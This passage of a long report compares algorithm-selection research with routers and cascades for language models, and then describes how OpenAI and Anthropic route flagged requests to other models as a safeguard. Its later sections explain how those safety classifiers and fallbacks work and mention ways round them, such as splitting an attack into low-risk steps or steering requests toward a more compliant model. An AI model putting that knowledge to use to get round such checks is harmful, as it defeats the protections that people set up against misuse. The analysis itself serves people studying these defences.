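| Gap closed by the last-placed entry (PAR10) | 53% | −151% |

The 2015 winner, zilla, was the newest version of SATzilla. Its average rank was 1.4 on SAT problems and 6.5 out of 8 on everything else. It won overall partly because 7 of the 13 collections came from SAT. For 2017 the organisers took at most two collections from any one field.

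Changing only the measure of success could also change the ranking of selectors. Two of the 2017 collections had the same instances, features and algorithms, but one measured run time and the other measured solution quality. A selector called Sunny did very well on run time, and the two versions of ASAP did much better on solution quality.

Luck also helped the 2017 winner. The organisers reran it on the solution-quality collection with 1,500 different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and found that it had about a 0.5% chance of doing as well as it had in the competition. With its median result on that collection, it would have finished third overall. Lindauer and colleagues recommend testing with several seeds or several test sets, as the 2015 competition did with its ten splits.

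More tuning helped little. The self-tuning AutoFolio improved only slightly when the organisers gave it 48 hours instead of 12, and in 2017 ASAP.v2 beat its refined successor. Picking the best of the eight entries for each collection would have closed 71% of the gap, whereas the winner closed 62%. Designers therefore face the problem of selecting a selector, which *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) addresses.

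### Which remedies carry over to language models?

Anyone can check a solution from a SAT solver by substituting the values into the formula. Choosing the wrong solver mostly wastes time, up to the time limit. But a poor answer from a language model often looks like a good one. The user may act on it and come to harm, and the operator may never learn that another model would have done better.

In the competitions, the selectors most like a language-model router were those judged on solution quality. They had to commit to one algorithm per instance, whereas selectors judged on run time could try several in turn and stop at the first success. On one solution-quality collection, where the task was to choose among 30 machine-learning methods, six of the eight entries did about as well as the single best method or worse. On another, the median entry closed two-thirds of the gap.

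Pre-solving works because SATzilla can detect whether a quick attempt has succeeded. The equivalent for language models is a cascade, which tries a weak model first and can be only as reliable as the check on that model's answer. Code can be checked by running tests, but there is no such test for medical advice. The backup solver is easier to copy. Any service needs a default model for requests that its router fails to score, and SATzilla's builders offer a good rule for choosing one: compare the models on those requests rather than on average traffic. For safety, the comparison should count harmful answers.

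The arithmetic of cost-sensitive training also works for routers, but the weights are much harder to obtain. SATzilla's builders measured them in seconds of running time. For a router, someone has to decide how many slightly worse answers are as bad as one answer that helps a poisoner, and the router's choices will depend on that judgement.

Holding out whole classes of problem is at least as important for routers. The safety routers that Bhatti and Vaddina tested on unfamiliar categories of harm usually fell back on a single model, much as Petelin's selectors did no better than a fixed ranking on unfamiliar functions. Collecting more training data helps less than it did for solvers, because the data go out of date. A given version of a solver behaves the same way over time, so ASlib's tables stay valid, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model has to answer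 all the training requests before a router can learn when to use it. An operator can also move the threshold at any time, which changes who gets which model without retraining.

Held-out tests also assume that nobody writes inputs in response to the selector. That is a fair assumption for SAT, where researchers evolve instances that are hard for one solver and easy for another, as Kerschke and colleagues describe, but do so to understand the solvers. Some users of a language model, however, have a reason to steer their requests to the most compliant model, and a fixed test set will not represent those requests once the users start adapting to the router.

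Marginal contribution also works well as a measure for AI models. An operator who has recorded every model's answers to a set of requests can retrain the router without one model and see what changes. The stakes are higher than with solvers, though, because no time limit caps the damage from a bad choice. An extra model can make the best possible routing safer, but it can also make the worst possible routing more dangerous. A cheap model that improves average cost or quality may therefore make routing less safe, so the operator has to measure its effect on safety separately.

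Repeated runs are just as necessary, since language models usually answer with some randomness. Suppose three models each answer a dangerous request unsafely 10% of the time, independently. If an evaluator runs each model once per request, all three will fail on only one request in a thousand, so a perfect router would appear to have a failure rate of 0.1%. But no real router that picks one model in advance could get below 10%.

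Sunny and ASAP swapped places in the competition rankings when the organisers changed only what they scored, so a router's high rank for cost or answer quality is weak evidence that it handles dangerous requests well. Choosing a different router for each field might have helped in the competitions, but it is harder in a general chatbot because requests arrive unlabelled and the system must first sort them by field.

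## How do routers and cascades for language models choose, and how well?

SATzilla learned from run times, which are easy to measure, but a router for language models usually has to learn from judgements about which of two answers is better, and good judgements are scarce. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) built four routers from such judgements, and later benchmarks use it as a standard comparison. All four choose a model before any model has answered.

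### Predicting which model would win

The score in these routers is the estimated probability that the strong model would win, and requests that reach the threshold go to the strong model. Training adjusts the router's parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_{(q,\,l)} \log P_\theta(l \mid q)$$

where q is a past request and l records whether the strong model won, the weak model won or they tied.

The operator sets the threshold from a sample of ordinary traffic, so the estimates need to put requests in a sensible order but don't have to be accurate. When the mix of requests changes, the share sent to the strong model changes too, and the operator has to set the threshold again.

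A win probability leaves out the size of the win. If the strong model's answer is always slightly better, the router estimates a probability near 1, even though the weak model's answer would have been fine. If the weak model gives a disastrous answer one time in five and otherwise ties, the estimate is about 0.2. SATzilla's designers corrected the same weakness by weighting each training formula according to how bad a mistake on it would be.

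All four routers learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. After dropping very short requests, Ong and colleagues had about 65,000 votes on 64 models. Each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score. They counted models in the top two tiers as strong and those in the third as weak. They trained the routers on the requests and the winners but not the answers.

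Ong and colleagues also tried two kinds of extra data. One was about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers, from the MMLU benchmark. The other, which cost about $700 in total, was about 120,000 requests for which GPT-4 compared its own answer with one from Mixtral-8x7B. *Meta-Router* describes such preference data, whether from crowds or AI judges, as cheap but often biased.

### The four RouteLLM designs

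Two of the designs start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts have similar lists. The other two take the text of the request directly as input.

**Similarity-weighted ranking** compares the new request with every request in the training data. Each old vote gets a weight of

$$\omega = 10^{\,1+S}$$

where S measures how similar the two requests are. A vote with a similarity of 1 therefore counts ten times as much as one with a similarity of 0. The router then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches, to the weighted votes. This gives the strong and weak models ratings ξ_s and ξ_w for this particular request, and

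$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_w - \xi_s}}$$

Equal ratings give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 for the strong model gives 0.73. This design needs no training in advance, but it must refit the ratings for every request. It handled only 2.9 requests per second.

**Matrix factorisation** borrows from systems that recommend films by learning a list of numbers for each viewer and each film. Here the router learns a list v_m for each model and combines it with the request's embedding v_q to produce a quality score:

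$$\delta(m, q) = w_2^{\top}\big(v_m \odot (W_1^{\top} v_q + b)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries, but one might come to represent something like mathematics, and a model with a large value there would then score well on mathematical requests. The router calculates the probability that the strong model wins by passing the difference between the two models' scores through an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This router handled 155 requests per second.

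**The BERT classifier** uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to turn a text into a summary vector, which a final layer converts into a win probability. Ong and colleagues retrained the whole network on the votes, not just the last layer.

**The causal language model** is Llama 3 8B, an ordinary text-generating model and by far the largest of the four. It receives the request inside an instruction and predicts the next token (a unit of text). Ong and colleagues added the possible outcomes of a comparison to its vocabulary as tokens, and the router uses the probabilities the model gives those tokens as its estimate.

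To score the routers, Ong and colleagues measured how much of the quality difference between the two models each one recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{router} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

They averaged this over ten threshold settings, from sending few requests to the strong model to sending nearly all. Choosing at random scores about 0.5. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and Mixtral, first with Arena votes alone and then with the extra data. MT-Bench has 160 open-ended questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

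| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| BERT classifier | 0.39 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Causal language model | 0.57 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.46 → 0.62 |

No router trained only on votes did much better than chance on MMLU or GSM8K. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those questions and the ones people ask on Chatbot Arena. Adding the 1,500 MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, raised every router's MMLU score. No design was best in every case, and Ong and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the differences.

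*RouteLLM*'s best-known claim is that routing can cut costs by more than half without sacrificing quality. On MT-Bench, the best router recovered half the quality gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 while sending 13.4% of requests to GPT-4. Random choice needed 49%, or 3.66 times as many. On MMLU and GSM8K the ratios were only 1.4 and 1.5, and they fell to 1.1 and 1.3 for recovering 80% of the gap. The headline figure therefore depends on a benchmark with 160 questions. The ratios also show only how much the router improves on random choice, and a router that recovers half the gap still gives worse answers than GPT-4 would.

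The routers did transfer well to new models. Without retraining, they scored between 0.66 and 0.77 on MT-Bench when choosing between two Claude 3 models or two Llama 3.1 models. This suggests they had learned which requests are hard for weaker models in general. A router that has learned only this will miss a flaw specific to one model.

The gap recovered is measured between the two models, while the gap closed in algorithm selection is measured between the single best solver and the virtual best solver. Always using the strong model recovers the whole of the first gap, but it closes none of the second if the strong model is the single best solver, as it usually is. In that case, a router that recovers 80% is worse than the single best solver, so its gap closed is negative. RouteLLM's scores therefore measure how cheaply a router can approach the strong model's quality, while the gap closed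 measures whether it can exceed that quality.

### Cascades and the judge

A cascade can wait for an answer before deciding whether to pay for a better one. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied this old idea to the commercial language models of the time, whose prices differed by a factor of up to about 100. The system picks three models from twelve and tries them in order. After each answer, a judge uses the request and the answer to score the answer's reliability between 0 and 1. If the score is above that model's threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the system sends the request to the next model.

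For the judge, Chen and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any of the twelve, on examples with known answers. They chose the models and thresholds together to get the most correct answers within a budget.

In one test, the system had to decide whether a financial headline implied that the price of gold was going up, going down, staying neutral or none of these. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, it chose to query GPT-J first, then J1-Large, then GPT-4. It accepted GPT-J's answer only if the score exceeded 0.96, but accepted J1-Large's with any score above 0.37. The second threshold is probably lower because rejecting J1-Large's answer meant paying for GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate.

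A cascade can beat its own strongest model because cheap models are sometimes right when expensive ones are wrong. On about 6% of all headlines, GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong. But the judge's task was easy in this test, because there were only four possible answers and the judge was trained on thousands of headlines from the same collection. An open-ended chat service has no comparable set of correct answers.

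### When is low confidence a good reason to defer?

Many cascades have no separate judge. They defer, meaning that they pass the request to the next model, whenever the first model has low confidence in its own answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is the right rule. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the chances that the first and second models answer request x correctly, and let c be the cost of calling the second model, in the same units. The best possible rule is to defer when

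$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c$$

The rule depends on how much the second model would improve the answer, but confidence in the first model reflects only p₁, the first model's chance of being right. Suppose that on request A the first model has a 40% chance of being right and the second has a 45% chance. On request B, the first has a 70% chance and the second has a 95% chance. A rule based on confidence would send A to the second model first, raising the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points, although sending B would raise it by 25.

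Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the confidence rule is as good as the best rule if ranking requests by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. This condition holds, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every request. They then use image classifiers to test three situations in which the condition fails.

In the first case, the second model was a specialist, trained on every dog picture in a large collection but only a few percent of the other pictures. The confidence rule sent it pictures on which the first model had low confidence, including many that weren't of dogs. In the second case, training images from some classes had random labels. Neither model could do better than chance on those classes, so deferring to the larger model added computation without improving accuracy. In the third case, some classes were rare in the training data but common in the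 test data. The larger model was more accurate on those classes, but the first model's confidence didn't reflect this.

Comparing both models' confidence fixed the specialist case, but it requires running both models, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, whether the second would do better. The network beat the confidence rule in all three situations, but in one further test it fitted its training data and failed on new images. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) similarly uses a deferral rule that combines estimates of both models' confidence.

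All three failures probably occur with language models too. The next model in a cascade may be a coding specialist, some questions have no agreed answer, and people ask about events after training. Low confidence is therefore a sound reason to defer when the second model is reliably good across all kinds of requests. This is more plausible for a leading general-purpose model than for a specialist.

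### What a cascade costs

Suppose the weak model costs 1 per request and the strong model 20. This is a realistic ratio. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *LLMRouterBench*, GPT-5 cost 18 times as much as the open model Qwen3-235B on the same questions. Every request in the cascade pays for the weak model, and a share d also pays for the strong one, so the average cost is

$$1 + 20d$$

Using the strong model every time costs 20, so the cascade is cheaper as long as d is below 95%. If the strong model cost only twice as much as the weak one, the limit would be 50%. A judge that costs j per request lowers the limit to 1 − (1 + j)/r, where r is the strong model's price divided by the weak model's.

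A router that sends the same share d of requests to the strong model needs only one answer per request, so its average cost is 1 + 19d. At a share of 30%, the cascade costs 7.0 and the router 6.7. With prices this far apart, the weak model's discarded answers add very little to the cost, and the cascade's main drawback is the delay.

The formula leaves out the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the weak model answers 700 out of 1,000 requests correctly and the strong model answers 900 correctly. Suppose also that the strong model fails only on requests where the weak one fails too. A lenient judge accepts 90% of the weak model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A strict judge accepts 60% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones.

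| Rule | Share deferred | Cost per request | Wrong answers accepted from the weak model | Wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 0% | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
| Cascade, lenient judge | 28% | 6.6 | 90 | 160 |
| Cascade, strict judge | 56.5% | 12.3 | 15 | 110 |
| Strong model only | – | 20.0 | – | 100 |

The lenient judge saves two-thirds of the bill but adds 60 errors per 1,000 requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. The strict judge is better once a wrong answer costs more than 114 times the weak model's fee, and using the strong model for everything is best above 770 times the fee. If the weak model costs a tenth of a cent per request, the second threshold is 77 cents, which is more than the damage from a bad rhyme in a birthday card but far less than the damage from a wrong drug dose.

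### How close do routers come to the virtual best solver?

Testing a router requires a record of how each model performed on each request, similar to the tables ASlib provides for solvers. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) was an early collection of such records, with more than 405,000 outcomes. Larger collections followed as companies began to sell routers.

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 commercial and academic routers on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. They rated each question's difficulty by counting how many of 42 models answered it correctly. Every router fell short of the best achievable accuracy. Most got more than 89% of the easy questions right, but often fewer than 10% of the hard ones. MIRT-BERT, one of the more accurate routers, reached about 77% of the accuracy that perfect choices among its models would have given, at nearly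 five times the cost of those choices.

Two routers, CARROT and vLLM-SR, each cost about 35% less than their own best model, with accuracy less than 2% lower. Small changes to a request that weren't meant to steer the router, such as typos or paraphrases, often changed which model it chose.

RouterArena is less useful for deciding which routing method is best, because each router chose from its own set of models, so a high score may reflect the models more than the router's choices. The overall ranking is also questionable. It averages ranks on as many as six measures, and the published order puts MIRT-BERT fourth although its average is the second best. RouteLLM ranked first at picking the cheapest model that answers correctly, but ninth on the main score, which combines accuracy and cost.

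Li and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving most routers the same recorded answers from the same models. In one of their tests, which used 13 leading models from 2025 and ten sets of questions, GPT-5 was the single best solver. The table's figures for the gap closed are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Cost (GPT-5 = 100) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
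| Qwen3-235B only | 55.7% | 6 | −52% |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | 15 | −43% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 47 | −32% |
| Avengers-Pro, set for low cost | 60.4% | 11 | −28% |
| GPT-5 only | 66.0% | 100 | 0% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | 89 | 9% |
| GraphRouter, set for accuracy | 67.8% | 120 | 9% |
| Avengers-Pro, set for accuracy | 68.6% | 106 | 13% |
| Virtual best solver | 85.7% | 18 | 100% |

HybridLLM, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM could choose only between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, so they could not have closed the whole gap. But FrugalGPT's result is poor even for a router with only two models. Choosing between them at random, with the odds set to match FrugalGPT's cost, would have given an accuracy of about 60.2%. RouteLLM did better than GPT-5 and cost 11% less.

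Avengers-Pro, the most accurate router, is also one of the simplest, and using it doesn't require training a neural network. It sorts the training requests into 64 clusters of similar embeddings and records how well each model does on each cluster. It then sends a new request to the model with the best record on the nearest clusters, with an adjustment for cost. At one setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost.

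Most of Avengers-Pro's gain in accuracy came from recognising the type of task. When set for accuracy, it beat GPT-5 on only three of the ten benchmarks and was slightly worse on the other seven. Its biggest lead, 18.5 points, was on a software repair benchmark, where GPT-5 scored unusually badly in this test and other models scored twice as high. That benchmark accounts for about 70% of the router's overall advantage.

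A second test with 20 small models and 15 sets of questions gave similar results. The best single model got 68.0% right, the best router 71.9% and the virtual best solver 91.6%, so the best router closed 17% of the gap. Using one model for each set of questions, whichever did best on that set, would have closed 22%. One trained router, RouterDC, scored almost 7 percentage points below the best single model.

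Li and colleagues also tested OpenRouter's commercial router, which chose from a larger set of models that included GPT-5. It averaged 49.7% on the nine sets of questions it could attempt, about 16 points below GPT-5 on the same sets. A single good model is therefore still a strong alternative to a router, especially when accuracy matters more than cost.

### Why nearest neighbours keep up with trained routers

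The nearest-neighbour rule, which is even simpler than clustering, finds the past requests most similar to the new one and chooses the model that did best on them. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that this rule matches or beats more complex routers. When the test requests differed from the training data, it dropped 2.63 points, while the complex methods dropped 6.67. The distance to the neighbours also serves as a warning. If even the closest past requests are far from the new one, the router's choice is a guess, and the service can use a default model instead.

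Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *The Routing Plateau*, using 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. When cost was ignored, the top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour rule came first or second on four benchmarks and was 0.02 points behind the leaders on the fifth. Yet the best router on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the virtual best solver.

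Pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of the requests in some benchmarks, but their accuracy typically differed by about half a point or less. The requests that only one router got right were mostly offset by others that only the other router got right.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues think the routers have mostly learned which models are good in general. That works on easy requests, where almost any sensible choice succeeds. On hard requests, only a few models succeed, and they are often not the ones with the best average scores, but the routers kept choosing those anyway. Hard requests made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the routers' shortfall from perfect choices. On one benchmark with nine models, the nearest-neighbour rule ranked a model that answered correctly above one that answered incorrectly only 66.5% of the time, where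 guessing would give 50%.

More training helped only a little. Lu, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 requests, used a larger network to read them, and retrained that network for the task. The accuracy of eight trained routers improved by an average of 1.24 points, but was still 13.3 points below what perfect choices would achieve. The nearest-neighbour rule reached the same average accuracy as the eight trained routers when it was given the extra data and the larger network without retraining.

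Part of the remaining gap may be due to luck, because the virtual best solver's score includes lucky answers, just as it includes lucky runs of randomised solvers. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticises earlier routing benchmarks for this bias. To check its effect, Lu, Zhang and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and counted the model as right on a question if most of its answers were right. The accuracy of perfect choices fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. This method may still overstate the virtual best solver's accuracy, since a model that is right six times out of ten counts as always right.

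The router that ranks first may also have been lucky. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) examines how much of a router's gain remains certain after accounting for all the routers and models the researchers tried.

*R2-Router* (2026) goes against this pattern. It reports beating a version of CARROT by 4.1 to 8.1 points in all seven categories of its test on RouterArena. The score combines accuracy with cost, and the test used an enlarged set of models that included some built for longer reasoning, so the lead does not come only from better predictions. It is still much larger than the differences among the methods that Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested.

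Simple rules remain very hard to beat for routers that use only the request. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest also giving the router part of a model's attempt, or the model's confidence after a first try, because some difficulties appear only once a model starts working. Such a router would have some of the advantages of a cascade, but it would add the time and cost of generating at least part of an answer that might be discarded.

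## How do deployed services use routing as a safeguard?

The routers in those benchmarks choose a model to save money or improve answers. Since September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have also switched models based on what a request is about. ChatGPT sends messages from people in acute distress to a model that OpenAI expects to handle them more carefully. Claude Fable 5 and its successors pass flagged requests, such as those for malware, to an older model that can do less harm with them.

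### What each design assumes about the receiving model

To compare the two designs, h_m(x) has to measure expected damage and not just the chance of an unsafe answer. It then has two parts:

$$h_m(x) = p_m(x) \times u_m(x)$$

Here p_m(x) is the chance that model m answers request x unsafely, and u_m(x) is the average damage from such an answer. The distress router is meant to lower p, so it relies on the receiving model behaving better with people in crisis. That model may be just as capable as the one it replaces. A fallback to a weaker model is meant to lower u, so it relies on the receiving model having too little knowledge to help an attacker much.

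Suppose a strong model answers 5% of flagged hacking requests unsafely and each unsafe answer does 100 units of damage, an average of 5 units per request. A weaker model answers 30% unsafely, but each unsafe answer does only 10 units of damage, an average of 3. Switching to the weaker model is safer, even though it gives unsafe answers six times as often. If each of its unsafe answers did 20 units of damage, the average would be 6 and switching would increase the damage. Refusing every flagged request would avoid the damage, so a company that switches to a weaker model instead accepts some risk so that people with harmless requests get an answer.

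OpenAI can test its assumption by grading a model's replies to distressed messages. Anthropic's assumption is harder to test, because someone has to find out how much the receiving model could help a skilled attacker who got past its refusals.

### How ChatGPT handles messages in distress

The router that came with GPT-5 chose between quick chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen.

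OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the company's tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. These results are a reasonable argument for using the models, but only indirect evidence that they respond well to someone in crisis. Reasoning models also take longer to reply.

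By October, OpenAI had changed the rule. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes redirecting the sensitive parts of conversations, so the router decides message by message and the user's chosen model can answer the next message. If the user has selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, GPT-5 Auto, a distressed message now goes to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's quick default model. OpenAI chose Instant for its speed. If the user has selected a reasoning model, it presumably still answers.

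The switch to a quicker model followed an update to GPT-5 Instant on 3 October. OpenAI developed the update with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version. The table shows the share of each version's replies that contained no content disallowed by OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August version | October version |
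|---|---|---|
| Mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore likely to score low, and the figures don't measure how often either version fails in ordinary use. A language model did the grading.

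A bigger problem is that the addendum has no scores for GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning model that GPT-5 Instant replaced in this role. The results show that Instant became much better, but not that it handles distress as well as GPT-5-thinking did. They also don't measure how often the router recognises distress, and a better receiving model can't help with messages the router fails to send it.

The October 2025 rule appears to be the latest OpenAI has published for these conversations, and it mentions only GPT-5 models. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so a different model may well receive messages from distressed users today.

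### Codex and the move away from rerouting

OpenAI used the other design in Codex, its coding agent. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks.

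OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides risky cyber requests into three levels. Low-risk dual-use requests are mostly educational or legitimate work that someone could misuse. High-risk dual-use requests involve work such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or deploying malware on other people's systems.

A fast classifier first picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then reads that material and decides which level it belongs to, if any. This resembles a cascade, except that the subject of the text, rather than a poor answer, triggers the second step. OpenAI used the classifications to send some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, to track each account's behaviour, and to choose accounts for investigation.

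Whether GPT-5.2 was less capable than GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the test. OpenAI ran 11 simulated network attacks on both models, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 10 while the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 succeeded in 7. But in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.2 scored higher, with 100% against 86% on network attacks and 80% against 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular ran the two models in different software, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they cast doubt on whether switching between two such similar models would have done much to reduce the damage from an unsafe answer.

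An attacker might get past a safeguard that judges one request at a time by splitting a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI lists this danger as under-studied, and its analysts concluded that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed over whole operations or campaigns, not single actions.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets the user decide whether to switch models. According to OpenAI, when its systems flag a cybersecurity or biology request in Codex, the user waits while an additional check runs. If the response passes, it continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks.

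An account that sends too many flagged requests in a short time can trigger checks on all its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two models that use the checks, including requests unrelated to security or biology. These account-level checks are temporary, but new suspicious activity extends them.

OpenAI's rules for its specialised cyber models rely even less on routing. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the top level. If suspicious activity through the API, the interface developers use, passes certain thresholds, OpenAI temporarily revokes access to the model. Requests then return an error instead of going to a weaker model.

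A developer who labels each end user's requests with a unique identifier may lose access only for the user in question. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also rejects individual requests that look suspicious. OpenAI notes that its safeguards in Codex differ from these API rules.

### A request to Claude, step by step

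When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests flagged by the model's classifiers were answered by Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train a competing model. Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than a refusal.

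Suppose a programmer asks Fable in the Claude app to summarise a folder of old project files, and one of the files contains working code for breaking into a server. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. The code in the file can therefore trigger the cybersecurity classifier, even though the programmer's message is harmless.

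By default, the app then reruns the request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. It shows a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, and if they also block the request, the programmer can edit it and try again.

The app stays on Opus 4.8 for the rest of the conversation unless the programmer switches back. Switching back may not help for long, because the file stays in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. If the programmer turns off automatic switching in the settings, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the programmer edits the message or sends it to a weaker model.

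Through the API, the same request ends in a refusal if the developer hasn't set up a fallback. The refusal usually includes the category, such as "cyber". The developer can choose Anthropic's recommended fallback for each category or list up to three permitted models for the API to try in order. If all of them refuse, the user gets the last refusal.

Only a safety classifier's decision triggers this fallback. If Fable is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the API skips it and returns the original refusal, with a suggestion of which model to contact directly. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model, because otherwise fallbacks turn into refusals at busy times. These refusals inconvenience honest users, but they mean a capacity shortage never sends a flagged request back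 to the stronger model.

For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API keeps a record of which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model, provided they still have a fallback configured. This avoids paying for another attempt that Fable's classifiers would probably block, but the weaker model also answers any harmless follow-up questions. The record is tied to the text of the conversation so far, so a new conversation starts with Fable again. Anthropic warns developers that a request may go to Fable again at any time, even within the hour.

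If an AI agent calls other models from inside one of its tools, those calls don't inherit the agent's fallback setting, so each needs its own. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller model, also has safety classifiers but no automatic fallback in the API, so developers have to retry refused requests themselves or have Anthropic's software library do it.

Anthropic charges for refusals involving biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, even when the model has produced no output. It measures few false alarms in these categories. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, since someone who tries thousands of wordings has to pay for each one. Cybersecurity refusals are free if they come before any output.

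### Why the receiving model depends on the subject

Anthropic originally sent every kind of flagged request to Opus 4.8 but now chooses the model by subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send Fable 5.2's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The Opus models have their own safeguards, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The table shows what happens to a flagged request in each area.

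| Area | Fable models | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Development of advanced language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No check |
| Distillation | Refused in the API, may fall back in the apps | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 would be a poor destination for cybersecurity requests because its own classifiers pass the riskier ones to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long, practical biology research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5 therefore has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 and can receive biology requests that Fable 5's stricter classifiers flag.

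Opus 5.5 lost that status because it is better at biology. Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's, with Opus 5 as the fallback. Anthropic reports that on a protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The small difference suggests that Opus 5.5 would be a weak choice of fallback in biology, although designing proteins is far less than building a weapon.

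Each new model therefore needs its own assessment in each subject before it can receive flagged requests. In the meantime, flagged requests keep going to the same model while the main model improves. For example, if a security engineer's harmless request triggers a false alarm in Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers it, just as it answered flagged requests when Fable 5 launched in June.

Biology also shows why a safeguard can flag a much wider range of requests than the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5, without task-specific training, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A skill that helps to design gene therapies could also help to design dangerous viruses, so Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

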